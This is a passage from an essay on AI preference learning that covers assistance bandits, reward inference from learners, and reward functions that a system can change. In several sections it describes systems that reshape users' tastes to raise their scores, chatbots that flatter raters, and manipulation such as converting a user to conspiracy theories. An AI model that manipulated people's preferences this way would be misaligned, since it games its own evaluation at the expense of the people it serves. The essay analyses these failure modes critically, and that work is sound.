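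To avoid this, the robot has to explore on her behalf. It occasionally pulls every arm regardless of what she asks for, and otherwise pulls the arm she has requested most. The rate of these trials falls towards zero, but they never stop. Her average regret then approaches zero if, at each stage, she asks for the arm with the best results so far more often than for any other. The trials give her accurate averages, and the robot learns from her requests which arm has done best.

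People who learn well alone are not always the easiest to help. Take a painter whose sessions either succeed or fail, and who repeats a style after a success and switches after a failure. If vivid studies succeed 80 per cent of the time and muted ones 40 per cent, she does badly alone, because she spends a quarter of her sessions on muted work however long she continues. But if she requests a style from a robot that makes the final choice, each request shows whether the last session succeeded. The robot soon has all the information she has and can follow the best possible strategy for her. A more careful learner hardly reacts to a single failure, so her requests reveal less about how her sessions went.

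Chan and colleagues also show that for the robot to pick the best of N arms with an error probability of at most f, her requests must carry at least (1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits of information about which arm is best. With 16 arms and a 10 per cent chance of error, that is 2.6 bits, a little more than the answers to two yes-or-no questions with even odds would provide.

Their simulations used four arms and 50 rounds. The painter's simple strategy of repeating after success and switching after failure had a regret of 3.5 when assisted by a robot trained to help it, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy. Across the strategies tested, those whose first five requests revealed more about the best arm tended to have lower regret when assisted (a correlation of −0.82). When the robot wrongly assumed that the person already knew her tastes, its help made things worse for four of the five kinds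 of learner. One of these learners chose the best arm so far nine times in ten and a random arm otherwise. It gained 2.13 points over the 50 rounds with a robot that assumed the right kind of learner, but lost 3.95 with the robot that assumed it already knew its tastes. All these learners were programs, and the result would matter less if real people learned quite differently.

### Recovering more than the favourite

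If the shop runs out of vivid paints, an assistant needs to know how much the painter would mind, and it can't learn this from her favourite alone. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that it may not be able to learn this from the record of her choices either. They first consider a learner whose average regret vanishes, so that over a long run she loses almost nothing per session compared with always choosing the best option. A system can find her best option simply by guessing that it is whatever she chose last. With rewards between 0 and 1, the system's total loss exceeds her own regret by at most 1.

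In general the system can't learn anything else about her preferences. Suppose a painter makes vivid studies every time. One possible reward function gives vivid and muted work 1/2 each, and another gives vivid work 1 and muted work 0. She has no regret under either, but switching to muted work would lose her nothing under the first and all her reward under the second. The system can't tell the two apart by watching her, so whatever it guesses, its total error on at least one of them grows in proportion to the length of the record.

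The system can learn more from someone who keeps making mistakes. The second kind of learner chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(βR̂), where R̂ is her current estimate of its reward and β measures how consistently she follows her estimates. This Boltzmann policy underlies the earlier formula, which infers rewards from the logarithms of choice frequencies. If her estimates converge on the true rewards fast enough, the formula recovers the differences between the true rewards.

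Her early errors then affect the estimate less and less as she makes more studies. Suppose β is 1 and the true difference between vivid and muted work is ln 9, about 2.20, so she chooses vivid work 90 per cent of the time once she knows the difference. If she divides her first 100 studies equally before learning it, she will have made about 860 vivid studies out of 1,000, and the system will estimate the difference at 1.82. After 10,000 studies, it will estimate 2.15. The method needs the value of β, and the guarantee is weak for options she hardly ever picks.

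Both papers' guarantees assume a true reward, but the painter whose taste is a Pólya urn has none when she starts. After n studies, her share of vivid balls is typically within about 1/√n of its limit. This is fast enough for the theorem on Boltzmann learners to apply to her with high probability, if we define her "true" reward as whatever difference in reward would produce choices at the limiting rate. The system will then recover that difference correctly, although it was undetermined when she began. The guarantee lets the system predict what she will go on choosing, but it doesn't show that this habit suits her better than any other would have.

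One could instead keep the reward function fixed and include her habits in the state. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their simple rule to problems with states, where the system's loss is at most the learner's regret plus the number of states. But the urn gains a ball after every study, so it never returns to an earlier state. After a thousand studies it has passed through a thousand states, and the guarantee would hold even if the system had been wrong every time.

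The problem is worse for a robot that acts, because regret compares each arm it pulls with the best arm. If pulling an arm makes the painter like it more, the robot helps determine which arm is best. It could give her vivid work until she loved it, and its regret would then be very low when measured by her final taste.

### A tool that proves itself right

Suppose the painter has kept three studies, two vivid and one muted. If her taste works like the earlier urn, the urn now holds three vivid balls and two muted ones, so she will keep a vivid study next with probability 3/5. The fixed propensity that matches the urn gives the same probability. A tool detects that she leans towards vivid work and makes her keep only vivid studies for the next ten sessions.

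In the urn, ten more vivid balls raise her probability of choosing vivid work to 13/15, or about 87 per cent. When the tool's designers let her choose freely again, they see that she mostly keeps vivid work and conclude that the tool had learned her taste correctly. If her propensity is fixed, the ten assigned studies are not evidence of what she would have chosen, so the probability stays at 3/5. A tool that counted them as her own choices would predict 26 vivid studies in the next 30, but she would choose 18 on average. Checking predictions against later behaviour therefore reveals the mistake only if her taste was fixed rather than still forming.

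The tool would have looked almost as good if it had pushed the painter toward muted work. Ten muted studies would have left 12 muted balls among the 15 in the urn, and she would then have kept muted work 80 per cent of the time. The urn is riggable once the tool chooses her studies. To find out which kind of painter they have, the designers would need a test like the earlier one with assigned courses.

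Suppose the designers score the tool by how often it predicts her next choice. If it watches her choose freely for ten sessions and then predicts whichever kind she has kept more of, it will be right about 66 per cent of the time on either model. If it pushes her towards vivid work, its accuracy rises to 87 per cent in the urn model but falls to 60 per cent if her propensity is fixed. A designer who saw only the scores might think the tool that scored 87 per cent understood people better, when it had made one person more predictable.

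### Rewards that the system can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a general account of this problem. They extend the Markov decision process so that the person's reward function can change from step to step and the system's actions can change it. At every step the person is in some "cognitive state" θ, which covers anything that affects her evaluations, including beliefs, moods and tastes. This θ can change, whereas the discovery model's θ is fixed. R_θ gives the reward as someone in state θ would judge it.

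In one of their examples, Diana is tired and lying on the couch, and her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she values being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. A nudge energises her, and she then values nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired. If the trainer leaves her alone, she becomes tired again. No policy is best by both reward functions, so someone has to decide how to judge the trainer's actions.

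Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of judging it. The table applies each of them to Diana over ten steps, starting with her tired.

| Criterion | Whose evaluation counts | What the trainer does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each step | Nudges, for a total of 800 against 100 | Rewards changing people into ones who are easier to please |
| Final reward | Hers at the end | Nudges, for 1,000 against 100 | Ignores every earlier objection |
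| Initial reward | Hers at the start | Leaves her alone | Can lock her into her first preferences |
| Natural shifts | The one she would have had without the system | Leaves her alone | Gives up on helping her to improve on what she would have become anyway |
| Constrained real-time | Hers at each step, but the system may not alter how she changes | Leaves her alone | Often permits little except doing nothing |
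| Myopic | Hers now, ignoring later steps | Leaves her alone | Misses long-term costs |
| Privileged | One that the designers consider correct | Depends on their choice | The designers have to know which is correct |
| ParetoUD | All of them, each of which must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | Leaves her alone | Permits only inaction where the evaluations conflict enough |

(ParetoUD also requires the system to choose a policy that no other permitted policy improves on for one evaluation without making it worse for another.)

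Several of these criteria resemble current practice. Training a recommender system to collect clicks over time scores each click by the user's state at that moment, which is close to real-time reward. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers is closer to final reward, and Carroll and colleagues think this may help explain why chatbots flatter people.

Judging by the first preferences doesn't prevent the system from changing them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate the life once he has it. A system that serves his original ambition has to push him into poetry and keep him there. Shortening the system's planning horizon doesn't reliably solve the problem either. It can remove slow forms of manipulation, but it favors clickbait, because the user's loss of trust comes after the horizon ends.

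Most people probably think that Diana's trainer should nudge her. Carroll and colleagues then describe Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. He would hate this now but would want more conspiracy theories afterwards. Bob's case has the same numbers as Diana's, and the system's actions have the same effects. If it is right to nudge Diana and wrong to convert Bob, no rule based only on the mathematical structure can get both cases right. A fuller description could include the difference between the cases, but someone would first have to decide what that difference is.

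The discovery model resolves some cases. If Diana has always liked exercise and only forgets this when she is tired, her two evaluations reflect different beliefs about one taste, and the system can serve that taste. Carroll and colleagues agree that a change of belief shouldn't generally count as a change of reward. But they point out that current methods of learning rewards mix the two, and they doubt that researchers will ever recover a person's one true reward function, if she has one. A system will therefore infer changing rewards even for someone whose tastes are fixed.

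Caution can harm a person who was only learning about a fixed goal. Suppose the painter in the ten-session example is myopic, so she would never try vivid work on her own. A system that infers her reward function from her choices will conclude that she prefers muted work. By that function, a vivid trial followed by free choice is worth 5.45 on average, against 6.0 for inaction, so ParetoUD requires the system to leave her painting muted pictures. By her actual taste, the trial was worth 7.7 on average, so deferring to her early preferences left her 1.7 worse off.

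### Proposals since 2024

Later work has focused on which changes a system should respect. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral judgements shift while they are giving feedback to an AI. It suggests that the AI should ideally follow a change if the later judgements are better formed, and perhaps not if people have stopped deliberating over all the information they have. Methods for handling noisy feedback exist, but whether they are appropriate depends on why the judgements changed. The painter's case makes this harder, because her later judgement may be better formed either because she has learned what she already valued or because she has come to value something definite for the first time.

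Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, assume that people construct their preferences through interaction, and they want designers to govern that process. They criticise ParetoUD as so conservative that it would often recommend inaction. Instead, they propose limits on how a system may change a person. One limit, inner coherence, caps the conflict between her short-term wants, her practical goals, her identity and her values. Another, reflective endorsement, requires that she not be too dissatisfied with the whole course of events when she looks back at the end.

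Neither limit is enough without the other proposed limits, such as a bound on manipulation. Bob the conspiracy theorist, for example, endorses his conversion when he looks back. A tool could also make the painter more coherent by training her to abandon one side of a conflict. If she loves strong colour but values restraint, for instance, it could get her to stop caring about restraint.

Kanwal and Tran's model separates beliefs from preferences better than most, but its beliefs are about the state of the world, and it doesn't separately represent what a person believes about her own tastes. If the painter tries vivid work and finds that she loves it, a system built on this model would probably record a new preference, even if she had only learned about an old one. They cite research in which choosing changes preferences through learning and inference, most often when those preferences are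 weak or uncertain, much as the discovery model would predict.

### Five decisions

A system that learns a person's values has to decide how much weight to give her early choices. On the discovery model, these were partly experiments, so the system should interpret them as a learner's choices. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, show that a learner's choices can be more informative than an expert's. Suppose a machine has two buttons, each of which gives an apple or a banana at random. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so her presses don't reveal which fruit she likes. But if a learner who thinks the buttons matter presses one and gets a banana, whether she presses it again or tries the other is evidence of whether she likes bananas.

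In a larger simulation by Giles and Chan, the system started with a probability of 4 per cent for each of 25 possible reward functions. After 181 attempts at a task by a learner, a system that modelled her as an expert gave the true reward function a probability barely above 4 per cent. Its inferences were worst for the earliest attempts. A system that modelled an expert as a learner did about as badly. If the painter's taste is still forming, though, correcting her early choices for inexperience would be a different mistake, because she had no settled taste for those choices to fall short of. In the urn model, an early study counts exactly as much as a late one, while in the fading-habit model only recent studies matter much.

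The second decision is what to extrapolate towards. With two vivid studies kept out of three, the urn and the fixed propensity both give a 31 per cent chance that the painter will settle on keeping muted work more than half the time. With a fixed propensity, this is the chance that the system is wrong about her, which more evidence will reduce, while in the urn it is the chance that she will become someone who prefers muted work. A system that tries to give her what she would want if she were fully informed has a definite target if her propensity is fixed. In the urn, it would also have to specify which six weeks of experience to imagine her having had. A fixed aim of making whatever she will come to like does supply a target, but that target may be the taste easiest to satisfy, such as a love of ten-minute grey washes.

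Variety is useful to a learner, especially early on. When Chan and colleagues let a robot choose between pulling an arm itself and letting a person pull one, the robot learned to try all the arms first so that the person could see what they were like, then watch what she chose, and finally pull the arm it thought she liked best. The same robot would influence a painter whose taste was still forming. If it assigned ten studies, five of each kind, the urn would go from 60 per cent vivid to 53 per cent.

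The robot might try to be neutral by assigning three vivid studies for every two muted ones. The first five would leave her taste at 60 per cent vivid but make it harder to change, and the chance of her ending up on the muted side would fall from 31 per cent to 25 per cent. So even exposure that matches her present taste narrows the range of tastes she may develop. The effect on a whole community could be larger. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that generative AI tools improve individual creative work but make people's work more alike.

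It is fairly easy to decide whether influence helps a learner. It does if it brings her beliefs about her tastes closer to the truth, and her enjoyment will eventually show whether it has. Someone whose tastes are still forming may enjoy vivid work because of the influence, and Bob's case shows that her approval afterwards would prove little. She can still say beforehand whether she wants to change and by what means. For example, a painter might welcome a teacher who makes her look at strong colour for a month but object to an app that hides her muted pictures. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can represent such wishes only indirectly, and they suggest using a reward function to evaluate the change from one reward function to another.

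The last question is which of a person's preferences should count when they change over time. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order a burger. If she has learned that strict diets make her miserable, the later request carries more authority because it rests on better evidence about the same tastes. If she has come to care less about her health, she knows no more than before about what her earlier self wanted, and the assistant would have to choose between her earlier and later preferences. She might also just be hungry, which would explain the request without either change. In the fixed-aim formation model, the painter's later taste takes priority because she wanted it to from the start, whereas a painter with no standing goal never asked for that.

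### What each mistake costs

The examples so far make it possible to compare the mistakes, although the costs aren't on a common scale.

| Mistaken assumption | What the system does | Cost in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| She knows her tastes, when she is learning them | Treats her experiments as preferences | One simulated learner of Chan and colleagues lost 3.95 points over 50 rounds |
| Her tastes are forming, when she is learning them | Suggests nothing new, to avoid influencing her | A myopic painter loses 1.7 over ten sessions on average |
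| She is learning her tastes, when they are forming | Pushes the likeliest taste and treats the result as confirmation | Her taste for vivid work goes from 60 to 87 per cent, and later checks don't reveal why |
| She wants whatever she will come to like, when she has no such aim | Trains her to like what is easiest to provide | She ends up rating grey washes 9, though by her present taste they deserve 2 |
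| She has no standing aim, when she wants whatever she will come to like | Keeps back news about which tastes are worth acquiring | A painter who doesn't know that vivid work grows on people gets 6.0 from muted work instead of 7.2 |

Mistaking a forming taste for a fixed one is probably the most dangerous error, because the system's own results will not correct it. If the system wrongly holds back, the painter loses something but can still try vivid work next year. If it spends a year pushing her toward vivid work, her tastes may change so that she no longer objects. The difference between the two errors is smaller than this suggests, because a painter whom nobody encourages may also form a habit, and if her tastes were fixed, she may keep a mistaken belief about them for life.

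### Hedging between the models

A system can hedge by giving each model a probability and choosing the action that does best on average. This works for predicting her next study, since both models give 3/5, but it can go badly wrong when the system acts. Suppose the tool that is scored by its predictions gives the urn model a probability q. Pushing vivid work is worth 0.60 + 0.27q, while watching her is worth 0.66 on either model, so pushing has the higher expected score once q exceeds about 0.23. A designer who is more than three-quarters sure that tastes are fixed could therefore still build a tool that reshapes them, because reshaping them raises the score so much if the urn model is right. Averaging is safe only if the score doesn't reward changing her tastes.

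Armstrong and colleagues propose changing how the system is scored. Their counterfactual method makes any learning process uninfluenceable by having the system aim for the goal it would have learned under some fixed policy, such as leaving the person alone. In the painter's case, the score would depend on the taste she would have had without the system. That taste averages 3/5 on both models, so the system gains nothing by trying to influence her. But in the urn nobody can observe what she would have become, and the method shares the weakness of the natural-shifts criterion. A painter might have loved vivid work that she would never have tried on her own, and a system that aims only for the taste she would have formed without help has no reason to introduce her to it.

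A better compromise for ordinary tastes is a short trial, with the learner's permission, after which she chooses freely. In the ten-session example, one vivid study followed by free choice gives her 7.7 on average, while ten vivid sessions give her only 5.0. If her taste follows the urn model, one assigned study moves it from 60 to 67 per cent, while ten move it to 87. The short trial gets all the benefit of discovery in this example with about a quarter of the influence. The advantage shrinks when one session isn't enough to tell her much. For example, a taste for opera may take twenty evenings to discover, which is also long enough to form one.

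The system should leave out assigned studies when it estimates her taste from her choices, though it can learn from how much she enjoyed them. It should also model her as a learner, even if it's unclear what kind. In Giles and Chan's simulations, a system that modeled the person as a learner usually did better than one that modeled her as an expert, even when it had some details of her learning wrong. Chan and colleagues found something similar when they trained a robot to help a learner who chooses the best arm so far, with occasional random trials. That robot also helped all the other learners that had much room for improvement, but robots trained on some of the other strategies did harm.

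It is harder to ask for permission in a way that suits both models. If a person has a fixed goal but is unsure what it is, agreeing to a month of vivid work means agreeing to find out what she wants, and she can stop once she knows. If her tastes are still forming, the month will change how she judges it, and may also change whether she wants to stop. A designer can have her set a binding end date on the first morning, but this gives her preferences that morning more authority than the goal-formation model can justify.
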